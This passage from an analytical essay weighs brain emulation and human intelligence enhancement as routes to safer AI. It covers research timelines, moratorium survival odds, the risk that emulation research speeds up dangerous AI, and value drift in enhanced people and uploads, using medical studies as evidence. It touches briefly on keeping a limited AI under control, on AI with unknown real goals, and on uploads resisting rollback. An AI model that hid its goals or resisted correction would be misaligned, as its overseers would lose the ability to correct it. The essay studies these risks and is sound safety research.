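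Some of the work consists of waiting for cells and chemicals. If a ten-year project involves seven years of analysis and three of growing, soaking and photographing tissue, an AI that made the analysis instantaneous would still leave three years. Schons similarly doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of steps that have to happen one after another.

Several steps would set the pace:

- **Learning the update rules.** Researchers would grow neurons, stimulate them and measure how they change. The neurons take one to three months to mature, however clever the experimenter is. A million measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many it would take.
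- **Testing on animals.** A scan destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to record an important protein couldn't go back for it. They would want to copy at least one mouse first, and each attempt might take two months. Careful researchers would probably copy a monkey as well.
- **Scanning the human brain.** Preparing the tissue takes several weeks at the very least. The scan itself would take a year with 16,000 microscopes, or three months with four times as many, and someone would have to build them.

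An AI might replace many of the experiments on neurons with simulations of the molecules inside them. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. But an AI could invent better simulation methods, whereas it can't make real neurons mature faster. It might also find an entirely different way to scan a brain. The memo's author doubts this, because the scan has to extract petabytes of information from deep inside soft tissue, but admits not having tried very hard to think of one.

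Participants in the discussion of davidad's plan ranked the work by how soon AI could take it over. Tracing neurons in images came first, and AI already does most of that. Modelling the brain's activity and designing better microscopes came next. Managing the factories, including their failures and repairs, came last. The participants also thought AI would struggle to work out what a failed simulation was missing.

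A year may still be too short, because the estimate leaves little time to observe the finished upload. At five times normal speed, a mental illness that normally takes ten years to develop would take two. The operators would have to wait that long or let an upload whose mental health was still uncertain start designing a sovereign.

The estimate also assumes a superintelligence that can redesign neuroscience in a few months, which is much more powerful than the limited system the plan's supporters hope to keep under control. With a weaker and safer AI, the work would take longer, perhaps many years. Either way, someone has to prevent anyone else from building a sovereign in the meantime.

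### How long a halt would have to last

Suppose a moratorium has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The probability that it lasts two years is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the probability that it lasts *n* years is 0.95ⁿ. For 25 years, the probability is about 28%.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 1 year | 25 years | 35 years | 55 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 78% | 70% | 58% |
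| 5% | 95% | 28% | 17% | 6% |
| 10% | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.3% |

A 25-year halt starting now would last a few years past the date Schons gives for a generic human emulation. The first strongly enhanced researchers would need about 35 years to grow up, and the larger group about 55. To have a 90% chance of lasting even 25 years, the halt could have a yearly risk of ending of at most about 0.4%. The 5% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has ever tried to stop the whole world from building a profitable technology that runs on ordinary computer chips.

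The AI-assisted version looks far better in the first column, but the uploads would still have work to do once they were running. If they need a century of thought and run at five times normal speed, the halt has to last about 21 years in total. With a 5% risk of ending each year, it has only a 34% chance of lasting that long. Enhanced humans would also need time to do the work after they qualified as researchers, so the figures for biology are too optimistic as well.

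The risk probably wouldn't stay constant in practice. A halt might be weakest in its first few years, before inspectors and habits were in place. It might also weaken later, as chips and training methods improved until a small group could build dangerous AI in secret. Visible progress on enhancement could make governments more patient by giving them something to wait for, but it could also make a country that was falling behind more willing to leave the halt.

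### What arriving earlier is worth

If a halt might collapse at any time, it seems obvious that people should start spending on emulation now, so that uploads are ready sooner. The memo's author calculated how much this would help in a world that already has AGI and has stopped there. Let *h* be the monthly risk of collapse, *T* the number of months until the uploads are ready, and Δ the number of months saved by starting early. The spending makes a difference only if the halt survives until month *T* and then collapses before month *T* + Δ, when the uploads would otherwise have been ready. The probability of this is:

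**e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ)) ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)**

Here e is about 2.718. The probability is small if *h* is very low, because the halt would last long enough anyway. It is also small if *h* is very high, because the halt would collapse before the uploads were ready with or without the spending. Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero shows that the probability is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals:

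**Δ / (eT)**

The memo's author assumes that *T* is 12 months and guesses that spending $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 months. The gain is then at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points. The author lowers this to 0.3 percentage points because the risk is unlikely to have exactly the value that makes early spending most useful.

The algebra is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the guess of 0.3 months. The author chose such a small number because an AGI would quickly redo most of what neuroscientists had learned beforehand. In the moratorium version there is no AGI to redo that work, so early research keeps its value. If extra money meant the first enhanced researchers arrived in 30 years instead of 35, the chance of having them before a collapse would rise from about 17% to 21%, assuming a 5% yearly risk of collapse.

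The limit of Δ/(eT) also holds only if the risk is constant. Suppose governments agree to a halt of exactly twelve months, and the uploads are due a week after it ends. Saving nine days would then decide whether the uploads arrive in time, although the formula would allow a gain of less than one percentage point. Treaties often have review dates and elections change governments, so the risk may well be concentrated at particular moments.

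To estimate the value of the whole investment, the author multiplies three numbers: the 0.3-point gain, a 1% chance that uploads would be useful and the world would agree to a moratorium, and a 10-point reduction in existential risk if the uploads arrive in time. By this estimate, $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million. The 1% is a guess. Someone who put it at 20% would get sixty in a million, and someone who thought uploads would probably be unable to learn would get almost nothing.

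## Whether the research could speed up dangerous AI

Emulation research could help AI developers build a dangerous AI sooner, because they might use what neuroscientists learn about the brain.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called two technologies coupled when work on one tends to produce the other. He worried that people trying to emulate a brain would first get "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person. He expected such an AI to be less safe, on average, than one designed from scratch, because its builders could copy parts of the brain they didn't understand and, unlike an upload, it wouldn't have human motives by default. Even if uploads came first, people would have to survive their arrival and then the arrival of AI. He thought pursuing uploads first should appeal only to those who are quite pessimistic about how ordinary humans would handle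 AI. Supporters of the enhancement-first plan are that pessimistic, but they still have to address the coupling problem.

### The argument from partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong, extends the worry to nearly all research aimed at uploading. Its author thinks a finished upload would be worth its considerable risks, and objects to what would happen on the way:

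1. An emulation of a person has many components, and some are much harder to study than others, so researchers will master them at different times.
2. Researchers will therefore be able to make partial brain emulations well before anyone can make an upload.
3. Some of these will already contain part of what makes human brains intelligent.
4. AI developers will take those parts and use them to build more capable AI.
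5. Most projects will stall before they produce an upload, so they will have increased the danger without providing anything to make up for it.

A partial emulation in this sense could be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron; it doesn't need to think or speak. The author's rule of thumb is that solving nearly all the problems of uploading would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad.

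Whether the research is worth doing then depends on the odds of finishing. Suppose serious progress raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a finished upload lowers it by ten. The research would need more than a 10% chance of producing an upload in time. The forecasts in the previous section suggest the chance is lower than that unless AI development is halted.

The experiments on worms, flies and mice support the first two steps, since every model so far reproduces some of an animal's abilities and lacks others. There is much less evidence for the fourth step. The author has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet got very far. That may be right, but the history would look the same if AI developers didn't need ideas from the brain. The author also reports that the company Flourish has $500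 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm", and that the group Astera Neuro has similar plans and funding. So some funders think the brain holds ideas worth using in AI, though they could be wrong.

In the comments, one reader suggested working up from flies to mice and monkeys, because an emulated mouse would never turn into a superintelligence. The author replied that somebody else could make the emulated mouse cortex many times larger and train it like any other AI. The reader also thought that leaks would hardly matter, since AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway. The author answered that the case for uploads assumes they would have abilities that AI lacks. If so, others could copy those abilities from a computer before the upload was finished.

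That is a good answer to people who want uploads because they would be smarter than AI, but a weaker one to people who want them because they would be easier to trust. An upload no more able than the best AI could still be valuable if nobody knew the AI's real goals.

### Filling gaps with machine learning

When researchers can't measure some part of the brain, they may use machine learning to fill it in. They would leave the unmeasured values adjustable and train the emulation until it worked as a whole, much as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's visual system.

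The post's author argues that this makes an emulation more capable but less human. Many learning rules might help an emulated mathematician pass exams, but very few would resemble those in the original brain, and training would favour whichever worked best. The emulation might behave just like the mathematician for thirty seconds, then gradually become stranger as it learned in its own way. AI developers would also learn from this how to improve pieces of a brain with ordinary machine learning.

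Training the missing parts to match recordings rather than to perform tasks would be less dangerous. Zanichelli and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which programs learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. The post's author doubts that this would capture the slow changes, over hours and days, that learning depends on. Zanichelli and colleagues' main example, the discovery that larger synapses are stronger, covers only one electrical property.

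Researchers could also copy a brain without its ability to learn, which would keep the most dangerous methods out of the computer. But the author expects a copy that stays accurate for only a minute to be about as useful as a present-day AI model.

### Why a wiring map may be safer

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, defends mapping the brain's connections, which is one part of the research. Like the post's author, Byrnes hopes that scientists will work out later, rather than sooner, how the cortex learns, but he doesn't think a map would help them much.

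In the discussion beneath *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes argued that the whole cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm, so researchers can study it in a small sample, and they have already published thousands of papers on it. He thought a complete map would mostly show them more of the same, and would capture a single moment, while learning happens over time.

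Byrnes thinks publishing research on the parts of the brain that produce innate drives would help alignment more than it would speed up dangerous work, because developers can build a powerful AI without this knowledge. He describes these parts as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so three thousand would take three centuries. A map would help them choose which to study first. If scientists learned how the brain makes people care about one another, AI developers might be able to build something similar into an AI.

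Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Mapping only those structures would avoid much of the dispute, since the cortex is the part that worries both sides.

The post's author is slightly inclined to agree that mapping alone might be helpful, but doubts that studying drives would solve alignment without a deeper understanding of intelligence. The author and Byrnes also disagree about how much delay is worth giving up. Using admittedly rough numbers, the author wouldn't shorten a thirty-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten. Byrnes thinks a long pause is very unlikely and wants to start now, because even a basic human map might not be ready until 2040 or 2050.

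None of this makes uploading safe. Uploading would also need the update rules, which Byrnes hopes nobody will find soon. He agrees with the post's main conclusion about projects that aim to emulate a human completely.

### Keeping the project closed

A single well-funded project could, in theory, do all the research itself and keep it secret until it had an upload. The post's author thinks such a large and lengthy project would leak. The large staff projected in the 2026 memo would make leaks more likely, since people change jobs. Outsiders can also learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. Even the Manhattan Project, despite wartime secrecy, had Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

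A stricter project might try to copy the brain without understanding it, and destroy everything if the copy failed. The author doubts that this would work, and adds that anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a useful piece of cortex. Byrnes also considers copying without understanding impractical. He says even the fastest computer can't simulate every transistor in the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed.

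The author allows one exception. Racing to finish an upload might make sense if another company had already worked out the brain's most dangerous methods but hadn't yet built a dangerous AI with them, because a closed project would then have little left to leak.

### The one-day estimate

The author of the 2026 memo is much less worried, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day. The estimate assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends on the relevant neuroscience in a year:

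**0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days**

With lower and higher assumptions, the answer ranges from 0.2 to 4 days.

The 3% comes partly from a list of important inventions in AI. Two of them owe a lot to neuroscience: the original neural network of 1958 and the convolutional network of 1989, which became a standard design for recognising images. Most of the others, including the transformer used in today's chatbots, owe it little or nothing. Neuroscience might deserve 20% of the credit over the whole period, but almost none over the last five years. The memo also considers a rare breakthrough. If neuroscience had a 20% chance per decade of supplying an idea that saved AI developers five years, its average contribution would be 10%, and the $100 million would bring AI forward by about two and a half days.

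This method assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than a dollar spent on other research into how the brain computes. If the argument from partial emulations is right, it helps more. If a $100 million project had a 1% chance of giving AI developers an idea that saved them five years, it would bring AI forward by 18 days on average.

By the memo's estimate, the $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million, so losing even a day to prepare for AI, which the memo's author calls negligible, could outweigh the benefit. If an extra year to prepare would reduce the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 22 in a million, roughly seven times the benefit.

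### More able people, more able AI developers

Research on biological enhancement is less likely to give AI developers useful ideas, because nobody can learn how to write a program from a list of genetic variants. The worry is that some of the enhanced people would become AI developers themselves.

Benson-Tilsen sets out this case against enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Large training runs need data centres, but people can do theoretical AI research on ordinary computers, and this kind of research is the hardest to regulate. It also depends most on difficult ideas, so enhancement would probably speed it up most. Passing a law depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, and most of the voters and politicians involved would be people already alive, who would get little enhancement. AI researchers might therefore stay ahead of regulators, as tax evaders and film pirates sometimes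 do.

He also suspects that companies building large AI systems would recruit enhanced people more effectively than anyone else. Governments that feared falling behind a rival's enhanced population might speed up their own AI projects. He doesn't believe every argument on his list, but says some give him "real pause". Byrnes expects enhanced people to be better at both alignment research and building dangerous AI, so the overall situation would stay much the same.

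In the earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen argued that extra brainpower favours safe AI, and also suggested that people would have less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases. Today's developers can dismiss their critics as people who don't understand AI, which would be harder if the critics were obviously more able and better informed than the developers.

The last reply works only if most enhanced people agree that AGI is too dangerous to build. Benson-Tilsen's second essay gives evidence against this, which is that people keep joining AI companies despite years of public warnings. He also says that if society directs its smartest people into dangerous work, this is a hard problem that may take more intelligence to solve. He may be right, but this argument would excuse almost any harm that smarter people did.

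Without a moratorium, dangerous AI would probably arrive before the first strongly enhanced researchers could speed it up. Under a moratorium, these researchers could be a serious threat, because a theorist among them who found a way to build AGI on a few ordinary computers would make data centre inspections useless. A moratorium with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has an 82% chance of lasting twenty years. If enhanced theorists raised the yearly risk to 5%, the chance of it lasting that long would fall to 36%.

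### What would settle the disagreement

Some evidence could arrive fairly soon, because the MICrONS map and recordings of mouse cortex are already public. If AI developers use them to find a better way of training AI, the post's author will have a much stronger case. Several more years without such a discovery would support Byrnes.

An emulated fly or fish that could learn would provide a better test. If AI developers copied its update rules and their systems began to learn from far fewer examples, that would be a strong reason to stop before anyone emulated a mouse. If copying the rules didn't help, emulation research would look safer. But flies and fish have no cortex like a mammal's, so the result might not apply to mice or people.

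Byrnes's hopes for alignment need a separate test. Researchers could map the deep structures of a mouse's brain, find the neurons that make the mouse care for its pups, and see whether anyone can turn the discovery into a method for training AI. If nobody can, there will be little benefit to weigh against even a small risk.

For biological enhancement, the most useful evidence may be the careers of very able people alive now. For decades, psychologists have followed people who scored exceptionally well on mathematics tests as children. They could count how many of the younger participants now build advanced AI and how many work on making it safe, then compare them with people who scored slightly lower. If the share building AI rises faster with ability than the share working on safety, governments would need to change what draws people to each kind of work before the first enhanced children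 choose their careers.

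## Whether enhanced or uploaded people would keep their values

Under the enhancement-first plan, enhanced people would make the decision about a sovereign because they would start with ordinary human values. But those values could change during the enhancement or in the years after. An enhanced person whose values had changed for the worse would be more dangerous than an ordinary person with the same values, because they would be more capable.

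### Learning, damage and power

Suppose a researcher thinks it would be wrong to build a sovereign superintelligence without the public's consent, and ten years after her enhancement she thinks it would be right. She may have learned something new, for example that a rival is about to build one. The treatment may have damaged the parts of her brain that made her care what other people want. Or, without any damage, she may have stopped thinking other people's opinions matter because everyone deferred to her for ten years.

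Value drift is a change in what a person cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. Changes caused by damage nearly always count. When a researcher changes her plans after learning about a rival, that doesn't count, because she may still care about the same things. Changes caused by gaining power are harder to classify, since people who grow arrogant usually believe they have learned something.

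Requiring endorsement beforehand is also a problem, because nobody can endorse the conclusion of an argument they haven't heard. But they can endorse a way of reaching conclusions. The researcher could agree in advance to accept whatever she came to believe after long discussion with her critics, and to reject whatever she came to believe after a head injury. This works well while other people can still follow the discussion, but badly if she becomes so able that they can't.

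Intelligence might also change values directly. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) contrasts Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could want anything with Kant's view that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, much smarter people might give up some of their old values and be better for it, though their unenhanced colleagues might mistake the improvement for damage. If Hume was right, intelligence offers no protection against bad values. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

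### What each route could change

An embryo has no values to lose. A child born from a selected or edited embryo will acquire values from family, friends and teachers like anyone else, but the genes that raise intelligence may also affect temperament.

The genetic correlation of −0.25 between intelligence and conscientiousness, mentioned earlier, gives a rough idea of how much conscientiousness would fall. If genes explain half the variation in intelligence and 40% of the variation in conscientiousness, a genome that raised intelligence by 3.3 standard deviations would lower conscientiousness by about 0.7, leaving the person less conscientious than about three-quarters of the population. This would be unremarkable in one person but worrying if it applied to everyone designing a sovereign. Geneticists could select against this effect too, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests also choosing genes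 that favour exceptional health and sanity.

An adult who receives gene therapy already has commitments, and friends who would notice if those changed. But the therapy would alter a fully developed brain in thousands of places over a few months, and the patient wouldn't have a childhood in which to adjust. If it also dulled the patient's sympathy for others, doctors probably couldn't restore it, because the edits are permanent.

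Benson-Tilsen thinks value drift is much more likely in uploads than with the other methods. The structures beneath the cortex are especially important for values, and their cells vary more than those of the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take much more work. He also worries that modellers would fill gaps in the model with whatever made the program work, whereas in a child those parts are shaped by ordinary human development.

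Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original or a new person with the same memories. The plan needs only a copy that cares about the same things, which is possible on either view. Chalmers expects uploads to keep their originals' basic values but apply them differently. For example, someone who cares about their own survival would, once uploaded, care about a program's survival, and might come to value uploads above other people.

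The first people to volunteer for uploading might also be unusual. If scanning destroys the brain, only people willing to take an enormous risk will agree to it, and they may be just as willing to take risks with a sovereign superintelligence.

| Route | Whom to compare the person with | Main threat to values | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected or edited embryo | Other people, since there is no earlier self | Genes that also affect temperament | None |
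| Edited adult | The same person before treatment | Edits that also affect emotion | Probably none |
| Unaltered upload | Records of the original, who is probably dead | Wrong update rules, isolation | Restart a saved copy |
| Upload made smarter | An unaltered copy | Upgrades that also change preferences | Restart a saved copy, if the upgraded one can't prevent it |

### Making an upload smarter

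An accurate upload would be only as intelligent as the original. The more ambitious versions of the plan would then make it more intelligent, but critics have argued since at least 2010 that doing this gradually would also change what the upload wants. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview made the same point about all strong enhancement, arguing that keeping a mind's goals fixed while its intelligence grows is the hard part of the alignment problem, even when the mind is human.

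A person's values aren't stored in a separate part of the brain that engineers could leave alone. The same dopamine signals help people learn and make them want things. If engineers strengthened those signals to help an upload learn mathematics faster, the upload might also become more ambitious or more easily addicted.

Since nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, engineers might rely on trial and error. They would make many copies of an upload, alter each one slightly, keep the copy that did best on a test of reasoning, and repeat. The test would not detect a loss of kindness. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a harmful change in values that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such change after fifty rounds would be about 39%.

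The usual reply is that engineers could work slowly and check each step. If other uploads interviewed every new version and caught nine harmful changes out of ten, the chance of one getting through in fifty rounds would fall to about 5%. Long pauses would give the improved uploads time to work out how to prevent further drift. The uploads could also stop after a modest improvement and work on the alignment problem instead. Because an upload is a program, its operators could go back to an earlier version if something went wrong.

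This is a good reply if the checkers are independent. Copies of one person would probably miss the same warning signs, and checkers who had received the same upgrades might have drifted in the same direction. Going back also means stopping a conscious person who may object and may be clever enough to prevent it. If many rival groups owned uploads, the uploads that altered themselves to work fastest and copy themselves most would soon outnumber the careful ones. The slow approach therefore needs a monopoly or strict regulation.

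### What dopamine drugs do to people

Nobody has greatly enhanced a person's intelligence, so the best evidence about altered motives comes from medicine. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and doctors treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients who take them develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

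MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* reports on a study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients. At the time of the study, 17% of those taking dopamine agonists had an impulse control disorder, compared with 7% of the others. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) estimates that 46% of patients developed a disorder within five years, in a group where most took these drugs. The disorders were about four times as common among patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist, and more common with higher doses and longer treatment. They gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs.

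Parkinson's disease affects the brain's dopamine system, so it could be partly responsible. But doctors also give these drugs, usually at lower doses, to people with benign tumours of the pituitary gland. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of such patients and found that the odds of an impulse-control disorder were 2.4 times as high among those who took the drugs. Most of the studies assessed patients only once, and all had a serious risk of bias, for example because the treated and untreated groups differed in other ways. Still, the link appears in two different groups of patients, which makes the drugs a likely cause.

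Bilbao and colleagues also found no clear difference between treated and untreated patients on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire. A personality test might similarly miss a change in an enhanced person that appeared only in particular situations.

Relatives don't reliably notice either. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, asked 42 patients and their caregivers to fill in the same questionnaires separately. On the main questionnaire, the two groups had almost the same average total, but patients often disagreed widely with their own caregivers. Five patients scored high enough to suggest a disorder, and only two of their caregivers agreed. An earlier Swiss study found that caregivers reported more problems than patients did. Staubo and colleagues add that doctors had prescribed the newer dopamine agonists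 for several years before anyone recognised impulse control disorders as a side effect.

These patients kept their memories, their language and most of their opinions. But a drug that acts on one chemical system changed what some of them wanted, and few volunteered this to their doctors. The studies can't show how often a much larger change to the brain would do the same, or whether it would affect people's concern for others instead of their desire to gamble.

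### Why wrong update rules might act like a drug

The update rules, which nobody has measured across a whole brain, determine how an upload's experiences would change it. An error in them could resemble a long course of a dopamine drug, because dopamine is part of how the brain learns what is worth doing. Neuroscientists often describe this kind of learning with a simple equation:

**new estimate = old estimate + rate × (result − old estimate)**

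Dopamine activity rises when something turns out better than expected and dips when it turns out worse, and the estimate goes up or down accordingly. Dopamine agonists partly hide the dips, and *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) notes that they bias this kind of learning.

Suppose a gamble wins £1 45% of the time and otherwise loses £1. It loses 10 pence on average, and someone who learns equally from good and bad surprises will eventually value it at about −10 pence. Now suppose an upload's update rules make it learn 20% too much from good surprises and 20% too little from bad ones. Its estimate will settle at:

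**(1.2 × 0.45 − 0.8 × 0.55) / (1.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.55) ≈ +0.10**

The upload would eventually value the gamble at about +10 pence. On its first day, it would still have the original's estimate and would turn the gamble down, so an interview that day would reveal nothing wrong. If it normally adjusted its estimate by 1% of each surprise, it would start to favour the gamble after about 70 plays.

The 2026 memo on brain emulation draws a more general comparison between errors in an upload and the effects of drugs. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, tranquillisers impair memory, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme that breaks down dopamine measurably affects how people think. The memo predicts that an upload with slightly wrong rules would be recognisable but would learn differently, control its emotions differently, and gradually develop a different personality.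 Larger errors might put the upload in a state that no living brain could be in, where evidence from patients would be of little help.

An upload would also be harder to treat than a patient. Doctors can stop a drug, and Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders faded after patients stopped taking it. Correcting an upload's update rules would prevent further errors but would not undo what it had already learned wrongly. Its operators could restore an earlier copy, but they would lose all the research the upload had done since then.

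### Brain stimulation and brain injury

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and a device sends small pulses of current through them. The treatment relieves the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but some early patients and relatives complained of personality changes.

*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports the results of personality tests given to 40 patients before surgery and three months after. The patients rated themselves as less persistent after surgery. Their relatives also said the patients thought less before acting, but *Becoming more oneself?* points out that the patients rated themselves as unchanged in this respect.

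Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, found a better outcome with a different method. Before surgery, they asked patients to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as kindness, humour or determination. Patients and relatives rated these characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months after it. At six months, 4 of the 49 patients who finished the study had lost a meaningful amount of at least one characteristic, while 23 had gained. Relatives' ratings gave similar numbers.

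The treatment may have produced these gains by giving people back what the disease had taken. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes an Australian study of 11 patients and their caregivers, some of whom said this had happened. A healthy researcher has no such loss to recover from, so enhancement might bring fewer gains of this kind. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, also note the lack of randomised trials, which makes it hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease and of changes in medication.

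Brain injuries cause much larger changes. Eslinger and Damasio (1985) described a successful accountant, whom they called EVR, after surgeons had removed a tumour and parts of his frontal lobes. He still had an IQ above 120, but he lost job after job, went bankrupt in a business his friends had warned him about, and divorced twice. Saver and Damasio (1991) later found that he did well on tests of social and moral reasoning, so he could describe sensible behaviour even though he didn't behave that way himself.

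In a study by Koenigs and colleagues (2007), six people with damage to the same part of the brain considered moral dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing a whole group of people. The six were more willing to approve of such acts than healthy people or people with other brain injuries were. Some philosophers would give the same answers on principle, so an enhanced researcher with this kind of damage might seem to have found a good argument for sacrificing some people to save others.

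The age at which damage occurs matters too. Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had injured their frontal lobes before they were 16 months old. Both patients lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, apparently because they had never learned it. A similar fault could therefore be worse in an edited embryo than in an edited adult.

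These injuries destroyed tissue, which no enhancement would intend to do, so they are poor evidence about how often enhancement would go wrong. But they show that a person can lose their judgement and keep their intelligence.

### Highly gifted people

Naturally gifted people are the closest existing comparison to enhanced people, and they seem to have fairly ordinary morals. Frisell and colleagues (2012) compared the intelligence scores of 700,514 Swedish men at about 18 with their later criminal records. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The link was about half as strong when full brothers were compared, so family background explains part of it.

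Clever criminals may also be better at avoiding conviction. In Oleson and Chappell (2012), 465 members of a high-IQ society reported committing more violent offences than 756 people with lower average scores. Members of such societies may not be typical of very intelligent people, so this evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to rely on convictions alone.

Gifted people's values also change without any treatment. Lubinski and colleagues (1996) gave 203 gifted people a values questionnaire at age 13 and again at 33. The scores from the two ages had an average correlation of only about 0.4. So if an enhanced child had very different values at 33, that alone wouldn't show that the enhancement caused the change. Researchers would need to compare enhanced people with similar unenhanced people.

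This evidence is most relevant to people born from selected embryos, who, like the people studied, would have an unusual but natural combination of genes and would grow up among other people. It is less relevant to someone whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, because nobody in these studies came close to that.

### Power and isolation

The people who would decide about a sovereign would have more power than anyone has had before. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) tested the effects of power on a tiny scale, in games played for real money. A leader decided how to divide payments and could take more at the group's expense. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders did so more often when they had more followers or more options. In the second, with 240 people, leaders who had scored well on an honesty test behaved better at first, but power still made them behave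 worse over time.

DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power affects people differently depending on their character. Students wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had felt powerful, then could take up to ten points from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who wrote about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, and those who cared a lot took about 5.5.

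Experiments of this kind have a mixed record. Many Labs 3, which repeated well-known psychology experiments at 20 universities, included one on whether feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing others' points of view, and found no effect. How students shared a few points is also a poor basis for predicting how a person would handle control of the world. History is better evidence about great power. Many rulers became crueller in office, but we can't tell from history how many were cruel already.

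Uploads might also be very lonely. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft near Moscow. Basner and colleagues (2014) reported that one had symptoms of depression in most weeks, and that two men accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. The other members coped well. If a friend outside spent ten seconds answering a question, an upload running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience a wait of nearly 28 hours. Running fifty uploads together would help, but they could still grow distant from the people they were supposed to represent.

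### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that enhancing people's intelligence would be dangerous without an equally great improvement in their altruism and sense of justice. They claim that it is easier to do great harm than great good. As science advances, more people will be able to cause a catastrophe, and a single one of them could choose to do so. They think enhancing intelligence would increase this danger by speeding up science. They doubt that education can improve people's morals fast enough and want research on drugs and genetic methods.

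Their argument is stronger against enhancing many people than against enhancing a small group. If one person in 100,000 would cause a catastrophe given the chance, a random group of fifty has a 0.05% chance of including one, while a million people would include about ten such people. But a group that decides about a sovereign could do enormous harm through poor judgement, even if nobody in it was malicious.

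The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that being good requires the freedom to be bad. He argued that people would deserve no credit for behaving well if a drug had made them unable to want to do wrong. He also thought that many wrongs come from false beliefs. Racists, for example, usually believe something untrue about other people. He therefore considered better reasoning and education the best moral enhancement. He doubted that a drug could remove only the bad feelings, because anger and dislike are sometimes the right response to cruelty.

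Persson and Savulescu answered that people often know what is right and fail to do it, as when they read about a famine and give nothing. They added that someone who becomes kinder by taking a drug is no less free than someone born kind. EVR's case supports their first point. Harris's point about anger is also strong, since a researcher who could no longer feel anger might fail to resist a colleague trying to seize control.

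No known drug reliably makes people morally better. Crockett and colleagues (2015) offered people money to give electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. On a placebo, people gave up about 44 pence per shock to spare a stranger and 35 pence to spare themselves. On the antidepressant citalopram, the figures rose to 73 and 60 pence. On levodopa, which raises dopamine, people no longer treated the stranger better than themselves. So a single dose can change how people behave towards others, but nobody knows whether such effects last or extend to larger decisions.

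Oxytocin, a hormone that Persson and Savulescu discussed as a promising example, has proved disappointing. A 2005 experiment suggested that it made people more trusting, but Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 677 men and found no overall effect.

For the enhancement-first plan, choosing people who are already kind and honest seems better than trying to make people kind and honest. It doesn't require a new drug, and it doesn't alter their values. If engineers changed the values of the people who would decide about a sovereign, the engineers would in effect make part of the decision themselves.

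### Ways to guard against drift

Merner and colleagues' method would suit enhanced people well. Before treatment, each candidate could write down what they least want to lose and which future changes of mind they would accept. Friends could rate them regularly, and researchers could compare them with similar people who chose not to have the treatment. Because EVR did well on tests of moral reasoning, the researchers should also watch how candidates keep promises, handle money, and treat people who can do nothing for them.

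A small trial could miss a substantial risk. If twenty enhanced people showed no harmful change, the true risk could still be as high as 14% per person, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the risk was below 1%, researchers would need about 300 people with no cases. They would also have to follow them long enough to detect late changes, since the disorders that dopamine drugs cause can take years to appear.

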